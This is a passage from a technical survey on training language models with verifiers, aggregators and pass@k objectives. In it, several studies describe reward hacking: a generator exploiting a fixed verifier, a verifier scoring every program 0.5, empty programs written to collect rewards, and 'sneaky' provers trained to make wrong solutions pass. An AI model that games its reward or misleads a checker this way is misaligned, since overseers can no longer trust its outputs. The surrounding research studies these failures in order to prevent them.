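| Joint training, one reward | The generator's latest sets of candidates | The correctness of the final answer | Little during training, but the generator comes to depend on this selector |

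### A verifier for a finished generator

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained the generator first and then the selector. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 school arithmetic problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled each solution as correct if its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the selector, on these labels to predict whether a solution was correct. At test time, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the selector scored highest, which improved results about as much as making the fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

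"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" stopped training the generator after two passes over the data. With more passes, accuracy on a single guess kept improving, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. A generator trained for the best single answer would have given the verifier, which selects among the guesses, a worse set of solutions to learn from and choose from.

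A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics to tell one generator's good solutions from its bad ones. Such heuristics can fail when the generator changes, because a better generator makes different mistakes, which the verifier has rarely seen. *RL Tango* (2025) adds that a generator trained against a fixed verifier can learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

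A separate verifier can still transfer to a similar generator. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to rate pairs of solutions that Qwen3-8B had written. The verifier also worked on solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. With that generator, the system scored 77% on the 2025 AIME using three-quarters as many tokens as majority voting. The verifier also became much better at detecting when both solutions were wrong, in which case the system draws another sample. But this is a mild test of transfer because the two generators belong to the same model family.

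### When checking is easier than generating

A verifier is only useful if it can recognise answers that the generator can't reliably produce. Sudoku is a clear example, because filling in a grid may take a long search, but checking a finished one only requires looking at each row, column and box.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this advantage for 37 models on nine benchmarks. Suppose a generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If the system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer, that answer is right with probability

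$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

Lu and colleagues call the difference between this figure and p the verifier gain. This gain is more informative than the verifier's accuracy, because if a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything has 90% accuracy and a gain of zero.

Gains were largest on Sudoku, a logic puzzle called 3SAT, and mathematics problems. They were smaller on matrix multiplication and on questions about facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A matrix product can be checked without recomputing it, by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results, although Lu and colleagues say there is no shortcut. A model that recomputes the whole product doesn't benefit from this method, so the advantage depends on how the model checks as well as on the task.

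The Lean compiler can't check proofs written in ordinary language, and models are poor at checking them. On the benchmark *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026), the best model rejected a flawed proof for the right reason only 56% of the time. Two other models recognised over 95% of the valid proofs but only about 30% of the flawed ones. Models with better general reasoning were not reliably better at checking proofs.

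### Separate rewards for generating and checking

*RL Tango* keeps the verifier up to date by training the generator for some training steps, then training the verifier on the generator's new solutions, and repeating. The verifier receives a reward when its overall verdict matches the answer key. The generator receives a reward for a correct answer, plus smaller rewards for each solution step that the verifier approves.

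Early in training almost every solution was wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to label every solution incorrect. To correct this, each solution is weighted in proportion to one over the square root of the number of solutions of its kind, right or wrong. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one. With this weighting, the generator was twice as accurate on the 2025 AIME as one trained with ordinary GRPO, though that exam has only 30 problems.

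A single model can also learn both jobs. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and to rate pairs of its own programs. Unit tests decided both rewards. If the model gives a program a score v between 0 and 1, and the correct verdict is y (1 for a working program, 0 otherwise), the reward for that score is

$$1-|v-y| \quad\text{if } |v-y|\le 0.2, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

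The cut-off at 0.2 is there because the model otherwise learned to score every program 0.5 and collect half the reward each time. When both programs in a training pair could be wrong, the model could also earn verification rewards by generating empty programs that were trivial to reject. Singh and colleagues therefore used only pairs with at least one working program.

They tested the effect of stale data directly by training one version of the model to verify programs that the starting model had written before training, and another to verify the programs it was currently writing. The second version did better on all three coding benchmarks.

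Training the model to compare programs also improved the programs it wrote. For each problem, joint training used four sampled programs and four sampled comparisons, while ordinary training used eight sampled programs. The jointly trained model's accuracy with a single program was still higher by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points on the three benchmarks.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the generator writes proofs in ordinary language, so no program can label them. Mathematicians graded a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a verifier to predict the grades. The verifier could receive full reward for grading a flawed proof correctly even if it reported a flaw that didn't exist, so the team trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real.

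The verifier then supplied the reward for a generator. When asked to assess its own proof, the generator tended to call it correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. The team changed the reward to

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade the generator gives itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. A generator that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains why earns 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect, it earns nothing.

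As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, so Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on the new proofs. To label each proof, they ran the verifier on it many times and kept a low grade only if a further check confirmed enough of the reported flaws. The final model used many rounds of generating, checking and revising on the 2024 Putnam competition, and human experts gave its proofs 118 out of 120.

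### SPIRAL and the reward for the final answer

In *SPIRAL*, released in June 2026 and revised in September, Hamid and colleagues train a model to sample several candidate reasoning traces, then read a group of them and write a new solution. This second step is called aggregation, and only the new solution earns a reward. Unlike a verifier or a vote, an aggregator can return a correct answer that none of the candidates contains, so its accuracy can exceed pass@k.

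Let $y_1,\dots,y_n$ be the traces for a problem x, and let $y_*$ be the solution written after reading them. The objective is the expected reward $r(y_*)$, and its gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(y_{1:n})\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\log\pi(y_i|x)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_*)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_*|x,y_{1:n})\Big].$$

Here $f(y_{1:n})$ is the average reward of the solutions that the model writes after reading the set $y_{1:n}$. The first part trains the model to generate traces using set-level credit, where the value of a set is how often the aggregator succeeds with it. The second part is ordinary reinforcement learning for the aggregator.

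For each problem, the model writes eight traces. The algorithm picks four different sets of four traces at random, and the model writes four solutions for each set, making 16 in all. A set's score is the share of its four solutions that are correct. As in Poly-EPO, each trace's advantage is the average score of its sets minus the overall average.

Suppose all eight traces, A to H, end in a wrong answer. Trace A finds the right substitution but makes an arithmetic slip near the end. The results might be:

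| Traces in the set | Correct solutions | Set score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| A, E, F, G | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| B, C, E, H | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| D, F, G, H | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Trace A appears in both of the better sets, so its advantage is +0.25. Trace H appears in both of the worse sets and gets −0.25. Each of the other six appears in one better set and one worse set and gets zero. The update makes A more likely even though its answer is wrong. These eight traces would provide no learning signal for GRPO or pass@k training.

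The credit is noisy, however. If the aggregator succeeds half the time with a given set, the score from four solutions has a standard error of 0.25, as large as the advantages in the example. A trace can also receive credit because the aggregator happened to solve the problem from scratch. About 6% of traces appear in none of the four sets, so they don't affect the update. These effects should average out over many problems, but they make each update less reliable.

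The aggregator trains on the same 16 solutions, each scored against the others for the same set. In the first set, the three correct solutions get +0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75. The experiments use one model for both steps, but the method also allows two separate models. With two models, the first part of the gradient updates the generator and the second updates the aggregator.

Hamid and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with SPIRAL and with GRPO, giving each method a budget of 98,304 tokens per problem. SPIRAL generated 24 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and GRPO generated 12 solutions of up to 8,192 tokens. The researchers then tested both trained models in four ways.

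| Use of the trained model | SPIRAL compared with GRPO |
|---|---|
| Independent samples with a perfect verifier | Up to 11 times more efficient at pass@k |
| Repeated aggregation | Up to 13.5% higher accuracy |
| Majority voting | About the same |
| One long trace | About the same |

For repeated aggregation, the model starts with eight traces, writes new solutions from groups of four, and then aggregates those solutions again. (The paper's abstract puts the largest gain at 15%, its results section at 13.5%.)

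The pass@k result is more surprising because that test involves no aggregation. It suggests that the traces became more varied, and their token entropy did fall less than under GRPO. Variety alone doesn't help a majority vote, which may explain the small difference in the majority-vote results.

The gain under repeated aggregation is harder to attribute. GRPO did not train its model to aggregate, so SPIRAL might have scored higher in that comparison even if its traces had stayed the same. Researchers would need to compare SPIRAL with a model trained only to aggregate to find out how much the set-level credit adds. All the results come from one 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

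### Training only the aggregator

*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model only to aggregate solutions. Before training, the model wrote 24 solutions to each problem. In each training step, it read the conclusions of 16 to 24 of these, without the reasoning, and earned a reward if its new answer was correct.

If most of the stored answers were right, the model could succeed by copying the most common one. Hu and colleagues therefore kept a mathematics problem only if some of the stored answers were right, but fewer than 9 in 24. Later in training, they also dropped problems that the aggregator always or never solved.

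The table compares the result with majority voting on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition. The votes use samples from the starting model, which scores 75.4% with a single answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 4 | 82.3% | 193,000 |
| Aggregate 4 | 88.1% | 243,000 |
| Vote among 16 | 85.9% | 773,000 |
| Aggregate 16 | 92.9% | 869,000 |
| Vote among 256 | 84.7% | 12.4 million |
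| Aggregate 32, then 4 | 94.5% | 1.8 million |

Voting stopped improving after 16 samples, while aggregation continued to improve. Some of the difference may come from extra training that the voting model did not have. During training, the aggregation model also increasingly produced right answers after reading only wrong ones. It may have been combining useful fragments of the wrong answers, but it may also have become better at solving such problems from scratch.

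Using stored candidates reduces the compute needed for training, because the model doesn't have to write a new set at every step. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach in a model that handles images as well as text, using 24 stored answers from an earlier training stage. The drawback is that the aggregator learns to read the answers of an older model. The reward also does nothing to make the candidates more useful. Hu and colleagues leave joint training of the two steps to future work.

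Aggregation can also discard good candidates. When Singh and colleagues repeated aggregation with two models not specifically trained for it, pass@N fell with each round because correct but uncommon solutions disappeared. Choosing among the original candidates avoids this loss. With 16 programs per problem, comparing programs in pairs selected a correct one more often than repeated aggregation produced one, with fewer model calls.

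### Making candidates easier to check

The generator can also help the verifier by writing solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a large model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

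They then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller verifier. They prompt the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that it scores highly. After each round, a new verifier trains on solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, so it learns from wrong solutions that earlier verifiers scored highly.

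Over the rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier. The verifier also got better at picking a correct solution from a pool that was half right and half wrong. People judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

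Training one model both to solve problems and to make its solutions easy to check can reduce its accuracy. Kim and Lee try to avoid this by using two models. The first learns to solve problems and then stays fixed. The second, the translator, learns to rewrite the first model's solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, but it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer look convincing.

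On a set of school arithmetic problems, the solver scored 57.0%, the translated solutions 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. The prover may have scored low because it had no room to reason before writing its proof, rather than because of the game itself. The experiment shows that translation preserves accuracy, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, and there is little evidence yet that people find the translated solutions easier to check.

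### When both parts make the same mistakes

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers. If the verifier accepts 20% of the wrong ones, 87% of the answers it accepts are right. If it shares the generator's errors and accepts 70% of the wrong ones, only 66% of the answers it accepts are right. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the generator repeats the mistakes that the verifier misses.

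Lu and colleagues found this pattern in existing models. Models gained least from checking their own answers, a little more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of other families. The better a model was at solving problems, the more of its own wrong answers it accepted. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were similar.

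In two generations of Qwen models, reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the share of a model's own wrong answers that it accepted, but made the same models better at checking answers from other model families. One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its outputs, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Most errors left in a Qwen3 answer are therefore ones its own checking has already missed.

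The prover-verifier experiments support the same conclusion. Verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size became more robust over the rounds, but a verifier the same size as the prover did not. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, although they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

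Lu and colleagues studied models that had not been trained together, so none of this shows that joint training makes two models' errors more alike. A direct test would measure how many of the generator's wrong answers the verifier accepts before and after joint training, and compare the result with that of a verifier from another model family.

The risk probably depends most on where the labels come from. In *V1* and *RL Tango*, the verifier is penalised for accepting an answer that is wrong according to unit tests or an answer key, even if the generator makes the same mistake. *SPIRAL* likewise rewards only a correct final answer. The safeguard is weaker in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where models supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. If the verifier and its checker both missed an error, the flawed proof would enter the training data labelled as correct. Shao and colleagues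 report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in their quality checks.

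## When only one answer is drawn

A generator trained to work with a selector sometimes has to answer without one. A user may need a reply before eight samples can finish, the budget may cover only one, or the prompt may have no reliable verifier. The user then receives a single sample, so pass@1 is the relevant measure. Training for pass@k usually lowers pass@1 by a few points, but on some tasks it raises pass@1 considerably.

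### Training k against evaluation k

Walder and Karkhanis measured the trade-off by training copies of the same model for different values of k and testing each copy at several numbers of samples. The table adds more values of k to the earlier code results, which came from training on MBPP and testing on HumanEval. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Training k | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
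|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 1 | 37.7 | 42.0 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 61.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 2 | 36.8 | 46.6 | 52.7 | 59.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemma2-9B | 4 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 69.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 8 | 35.8 | 44.4 | 55.1 | 65.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2 | 64.9 | 69.7 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
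| Llama3.1-8B | 8 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 79.3 |

For each number of samples tested up to eight, the copy trained with k equal to that number scores best. Raising the training k from 1 to 8 lowers pass@1 more for Llama3.1-8B than for Gemma2-9B, and raises pass@16 less. On MATH, three models lost roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points at pass@1 and gained 5 to 6 at pass@16.

For a product that serves both kinds of request, the better version depends on the mix. Suppose some requests get a single answer and the rest get 16 samples with a perfect verifier. The k = 8 version of Gemma solves more problems overall unless more than about 85% of requests get a single answer. For Llama, the break-even point is 63%.

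About two-thirds of Llama's loss already appears at k = 2. The update rule also changes once k exceeds 1, as in the ARC-AGI-1 experiment, so part of the loss may come from the rule and not from k. Standard errors are as large as one point, so the smaller differences between k = 2, 4 and 8 could be noise. A run with k = 16, which treated all 16 samples as one set, did worse than k = 8 in every column for both models, including pass@1.

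### How extra weight on hard prompts hurts easy ones

On any one prompt, pass@k training pushes p in the same direction as ordinary training, so the loss at pass@1 has to come from the way prompts affect one another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* traces it to the weights that all prompts share. The paper measures the effect of one prompt on another by

$$\kappa(x,x') = \nabla p(x)\cdot\nabla p(x').$$

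A small training step of size η that raises p on prompt x changes p on prompt x′ by about ηκ(x, x′). If κ is negative, the prompts interfere, so raising p on one lowers it on the other.

Averaging κ(x, x′) over all prompts x′ gives the agreement score a(x), which indicates whether improving prompt x raises or lowers average pass@1. Some scores can be negative, but their average can't be, because it equals the squared length of the pass@1 gradient. Pass@k training changes the average by weighting each prompt by $w_k(x) = k(1-p(x))^{k-1}$:

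$$\nabla\text{pass@}k\cdot\nabla\text{pass@}1 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[w_k(x)\,a(x)\big].$$

When the right-hand side is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1. This can happen only if some prompts have negative scores and are hard enough that their extra weight makes them outweigh all the others.

Suppose one prompt in ten has a success probability of 0.1 and an agreement score of −1, and the others have a success probability of 0.5 and a score of +1. If we leave out the common factor k, the hard prompts contribute $-0.1\times0.9^{k-1}$ and the others contribute $+0.9\times0.5^{k-1}$. At k = 4 these contributions are −0.073 and +0.113, so pass@1 still rises. At k = 5 they are −0.066 and +0.056, so pass@1 falls. The paper derives a general threshold for k, but only by assuming that every strongly interfering prompt is harder than every other prompt.

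### A toy case with two prompts

The paper's toy model chooses between two answers, 0 and 1. Answer 0 is right for an easy prompt and answer 1 for a hard one. The model receives the easy prompt as the pair of numbers (1, −0.1) and the hard prompt as (1, 0.1), and it has one adjustable weight for each number. The inputs are so similar that changing the weights to make answer 1 more likely on one prompt usually makes it more likely on the other.

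The model starts with a success probability of 0.86 on the easy prompt and 0.10 on the hard one. The pass@10 gradient weights the hard prompt by 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9, and the easy prompt by about 0.0000002. One large step along this gradient raises success on the hard prompt to about 0.21 and lowers it on the easy prompt to about 0.72. Average pass@1 falls from 0.48 to 0.46, and average pass@10 rises from 0.83 to 0.95. The drop on the easy prompt hardly affects pass@10, because ten samples that each succeed 72% of the time almost never all fail.

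The conflict also arises with less extreme weights. The agreement scores are about +0.0021 for the easy prompt and −0.0013 for the hard one, so a small step lowers pass@1 whenever the hard prompt has more than about 1.5 times the weight of the easy one. Pass@2 already gives the hard prompt about six times the weight of the easy one.

This is similar to the earlier two-answer problem. A model that can barely tell the prompts apart does best over ten samples by giving both answers substantial probability, but a single sample is then wrong more often on the easy prompt.

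### Tests on language models

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* also looks for the conflict in two distilled DeepSeek models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The main test on the 8-billion-parameter model used 86 MATH problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time and 464 that it solved more than 85% of the time. The hard problems mostly had negative agreement scores and the easy ones positive scores. The unweighted average score was positive, but it became negative with pass@k weights for k = 32. The same happened with every other pair of cut-offs for hard and easy problems tried on that model, and with the 7-billion-parameter model, where only 29 of the 656 problems were hard.

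These tests show that the conflict can occur, but they may overstate how common it is. They leave out problems of medium difficulty, which supply most of the signal in ordinary training. They also use only the gradient for the model's last hidden layer.

The evidence from code is weaker. On HumanEval, 5.6% of prompt pairs interfered in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on 60 MBPP problems, 23.3% of pairs did in Llama-3.1-8B. But in the HumanEval pair with the strongest interference, the model had solved both problems in every sample. A prompt that a model always solves has no pass@1 gradient, since p can't rise any further, so the interference measured there is probably sampling noise.

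A full training run provides better evidence. Five copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct were each trained for pass@8 on 2,000 MATH problems and tested on 500 others. The table gives averages over the five runs. The cosine is that of the angle between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

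| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points and pass@8 rose by 1.65, both with a margin of about half a point. The gradients for the two objectives were almost at right angles from the start, so pass@8 training could do little to improve pass@1 even before the gradients came into conflict. The paper reports no matching run of ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from the objective and how much from further training of a model that was already good at these problems. The result also comes from a single small model on one benchmark.

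Interference can also run the other way, with progress on easy problems making the model less likely to solve hard ones. Qu and colleagues tried pass@k training for this reason, expecting a larger k to stop the model from over-optimising the problems it could already solve. As described earlier, this training did not help on problems that the model almost never solved.

### When pass@1 rises instead

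Training for k = 8 greatly increased pass@1 on ARC-AGI-1, and pass@k training has done the same on logic puzzles. Zhipeng Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) report the puzzle results in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Enigmata, a collection of 36 kinds of logic puzzle. Pass@1 was 4.7% before training, 12.9% after ordinary RLVR and 17.9% after pass@k training. On KORBench, which was outside the training data, the model scored 37.7% after ordinary RLVR and 47.7% after pass@k training.

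The conflict condition helps explain these gains. When a model fails at nearly everything, the weights differ little from prompt to prompt. For k = 8, the weight is 7.5 at p = 0.01 and 5.6 at p = 0.05, so pass@k training shifts little weight away from any prompt. If the hard prompts also need skills that other prompts need, their agreement scores are positive and the extra weight helps. The gains may also arise because ordinary training stalls. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues found that on text mazes, pass@1 stopped improving under ordinary training but kept improving under pass@k training.

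A low starting point does not guarantee a gain, though. In Walder and Karkhanis's experiments, Gemma2-2B reached a pass@1 of only 15.9% on MATH with ordinary training, and training for k = 8 lowered it by 1.7 points.

Results also differ for the same method and the same starting models. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek models on mathematics and found average pass@1 within 0.3 points of ordinary training. In the UCPO comparison, Lochab and colleagues found it 5 to 7 points lower on those models. The two groups used different training problems and tests, and nobody has determined which difference explains the gap, so a developer has to measure pass@1 on the intended task.

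### Returning the most probable answer

Some of the loss may disappear if the system returns the model's most probable answer instead of a random sample. In the two-answer problem, the model trained for k = 4 samples the better answer 53% of the time, so that answer is still the more probable one. Always returning it is right 60% of the time, the same as the model trained for k = 1. In the toy case, the step doesn't change which answer is more probable on either prompt, so accuracy stays at 50%.

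This requires no training, but it works only if the answers keep their ranking, and at very large k the two answers become equally likely. When the model writes out its reasoning, choosing the most probable token at each step may also not produce the most probable final answer. Pass@1 in the full pass@8 run above was averaged over 32 random samples, so it doesn't show whether the model's most probable answers became worse.

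### Training for k = 8 and then for k = 1

Another remedy is to optimize pass@k early in training and return to the ordinary objective later. Walder and Karkhanis optimized pass@8 for the first 1,500 steps and pass@1 after that. Pass@1 began to rise faster at the switch. The final model matched ordinary training at pass@1 and beat it at every larger number of samples they tested. They show this only as curves for a single schedule, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

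Zhipeng Chen and colleagues report figures for a similar sequence, in which pass@k training is followed by ordinary training. Each cell shows pass@1 and then pass@k, in per cent.

| Model and task | Ordinary only | Pass@k only | Pass@k, then ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
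| Seed1.5-VL-Small, problems with images | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 64.4 / 80.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 2.0 / 12.5 | 3.0 / 17.0 | 3.3 / 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B, mathematics | 21.2 / 48.7 | 20.9 / 52.9 | 24.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 7B, mathematics | 28.8 / 57.6 | 29.0 / 60.9 | 31.4 / 58.6 |

Pass@k training followed by ordinary training had the highest pass@1 in every row. On mathematics, the ordinary phase reversed some of the coverage gain from the pass@k phase, and most of it for Llama, but final pass@k was still higher than with ordinary training alone.

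The tables don't include an ordinary training run as long as the two phases combined, so some of the gain may come from training for longer. A second round of both phases raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@1 again, from 24.2% to 25.7%, but this could also be due to either the two-phase method or the extra training.

The large gain for Qwen2.5-7B also depends heavily on a few kinds of puzzle. On cryptography puzzles, its pass@1 was 1.2% after ordinary training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary training alone. Pass@k training may therefore have helped the smaller model begin learning a skill that the larger one could learn without it. In the other rows, the sequence beat ordinary training by 0.7 to 3 points.

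### Blending the two objectives

A developer can also combine pass@1 and pass@k throughout training. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues average the two advantages, using the share of correct answers in the group as the weight on pass@k:

$$A = \frac{c}{n}\,A_{\text{pass@}k} + \Big(1-\frac{c}{n}\Big)A_{\text{pass@}1}.$$

Hard prompts get nearly the ordinary GRPO update, and easy prompts get mostly the pass@k update, which is close to zero. With n = 8, k = 4 and two correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 under GRPO, 0.52 under the pass@k method and 1.43 under the blend. With six correct answers, the advantages are 0.58, 0 and 0.14. The blend is mainly like ordinary training with smaller updates on easy prompts.

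On the Enigmata puzzles, Qwen models trained with the blend improved faster than with pass@k training alone, at both pass@1 and pass@8. Another version uses entropy to choose the objective for each prompt, applying ordinary training to the half of the prompts where the model is most uncertain about its next tokens and pass@k training to the rest. This version beat both objectives used alone. When the researchers gave the hardest prompts even more weight than pass@k training does, pass@k improved quickly at first but pass@1 rose more slowly. All these results are curves from puzzle experiments.

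MaxRL, the method from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, blends many values of k and never gives easy prompts less than their ordinary weight, but it can still lower pass@1. In the toy case with T = 10, the hard prompt gets a weight of about 6.5 and the easy one about 1.2. The hard prompt therefore counts more than five times as much, and the step still lowers pass@1. But MaxRL's good pass@1 results on mathematics suggest that interference between real prompts is often weaker than in the toy case.

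*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* proposes several other remedies without testing them, including limits on the pass@k weights. Capping the large weights would not help in the toy case, because the easy prompt's weight would remain almost zero. Raising the small weights would help, but only if the easy prompt's weight rose to about 2.5.

A more direct remedy is to check each step for conflict. If the pass@k gradient $g_k$ points against the pass@1 gradient $g_1$, the algorithm removes the conflicting part:

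$$g_k' = g_k - \frac{g_k\cdot g_1}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1 .$$

In the toy case, this guard leaves pass@1 at 0.48 and raises pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.88, with the same step-size setting as before. The corrected step relies more on the one input that distinguishes the two prompts, so the model begins to answer them differently instead of giving answer 1 more often on both. In a language model, the guard would need a good estimate of the average pass@1 gradient at every step, but gradients from small groups of samples are noisy.

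### Training on answers that search recovered

Search can also supply training data for a model that will answer only once. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, had a model answer each training problem once and then sampled eight more answers. They kept one correct answer for each problem that the model failed on the single attempt but solved in at least one of the eight samples, and fine-tuned the model on those answers.

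The tests used two sets of multiple-choice logic questions. On LogiQA 2.0, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's single-answer accuracy from 50.3% to 62.6%. Training on an equally large random selection of correct answers raised it to 60.3%, and training on answers to problems the model already solved raised it to 55.8%. Across three models and both tests, the method beat random selection by an average of 1.6 points, but the difference exceeded sampling error in only one of the six cases. Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing, because drawing extra samples solved only about another 2% of its test problems.

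Correct answers to problems that eight samples had not solved were a poor substitute. Filling the same training budget with them lowered accuracy.

Mixing in problems the model has already solved seems to be a worthwhile way to reduce forgetting when the training budget allows it. On Llama, training only on recovered failures made the model forget more of these problems than random selection did. Training on every correct answer, about three times as many, reached 65.9%, mainly because the model forgot less. A generator trained for pass@k should suit this method, since it has a wider gap between its success rates with one attempt and with eight, but Liu and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-tuned models.

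### No penalty for bad candidates

Pass@k is 1 if any candidate is correct, regardless of the others. If one of eight programs passes its tests, the set gets the full reward whether the other seven have minor bugs or would delete the user's files. The same is true of max@k, which counts only the highest score.

Ordinary RLVR doesn't separate harmful mistakes from harmless ones either, because both earn a reward of 0. But it keeps lowering the total probability of wrong answers until the model is nearly always right. Pass@k training almost stops much sooner. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that the weight on a pass@k update can reach exactly zero. In the earlier example with eight samples and k = 4, this happens when only two answers are wrong, however harmful they are.

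Zhipeng Chen and colleagues tested the effect of encouraging wrong answers by giving a positive reward to 10%, 30% or 50% of them. Both pass@1 and pass@k fell, and they fell further with more false rewards. Pass@k training does not generally encourage wrong answers in this way, but it leaves bad behaviour in place once other samples succeed often enough.

The following point about harm is inferred from the objective, not from experiments. Suppose an agent completes a task 70% of the time and does something harmful 2% of the time, and its other failures are harmless. Its pass@8 is 99.99% and its pass@8 weight is 0.0017, so training does very little to reduce either kind of failure. If the system runs eight attempts, the chance that at least one does harm is 15%.

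Whether this matters depends on when the effects occur. A failed Lean proof wastes some computation, and a program run in an isolated copy of a system can damage only that copy. But if each attempt sends emails, moves money or changes a live database, choosing the best attempt afterwards doesn't undo the others. It helps to run the attempts one at a time and stop at the first success. In the example, this reduces the chance of harm from 15% to about 3%, provided that the system can recognise success and that a failed attempt leaves the task possible to complete.

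The objective can also include a cost for every attempt. If h is the chance that an attempt does harm and λ is the cost of harm relative to the value of completing the task, the objective for k parallel attempts becomes

$$1-(1-p)^k-\lambda k h .$$

The k-th attempt then adds $p(1-p)^{k-1}$ in expected success and incurs a penalty of λh. With the figures above and λ = 1, the penalty is 0.020 per attempt. A third attempt adds 0.063, but a fourth adds only 0.019, which is less than the penalty, so the system should stop at three. During training, the penalty applies to each sample separately, so the model is penalized for a harmful attempt even when another attempt succeeds. This requires a check that detects harm as well as success, and a test of the final result may not detect harm.

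A similar problem arises when a system loses its output filter. Suppose one generator produces acceptable answers 70% of the time and another 99% of the time. With a reliable filter and eight samples, users of either system almost always receive an acceptable answer, so training for that outcome barely favors the second generator. If the developer later drops the filter to save money, or publishes the weights for others to run without it, 30% of the first generator's answers are unacceptable, compared with 1% of the second's. Testing single, unfiltered samples beforehand would reveal this difference, but testing the complete system would not.

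## When the selector makes mistakes or differs from training

Pass@k measures the accuracy of a system whose selector always finds a correct candidate when there is one. Most selectors sometimes choose a wrong candidate instead, so accuracy levels off below pass@N however many samples the system draws. On hard prompts, this plateau can be very low.

### The precision ceiling

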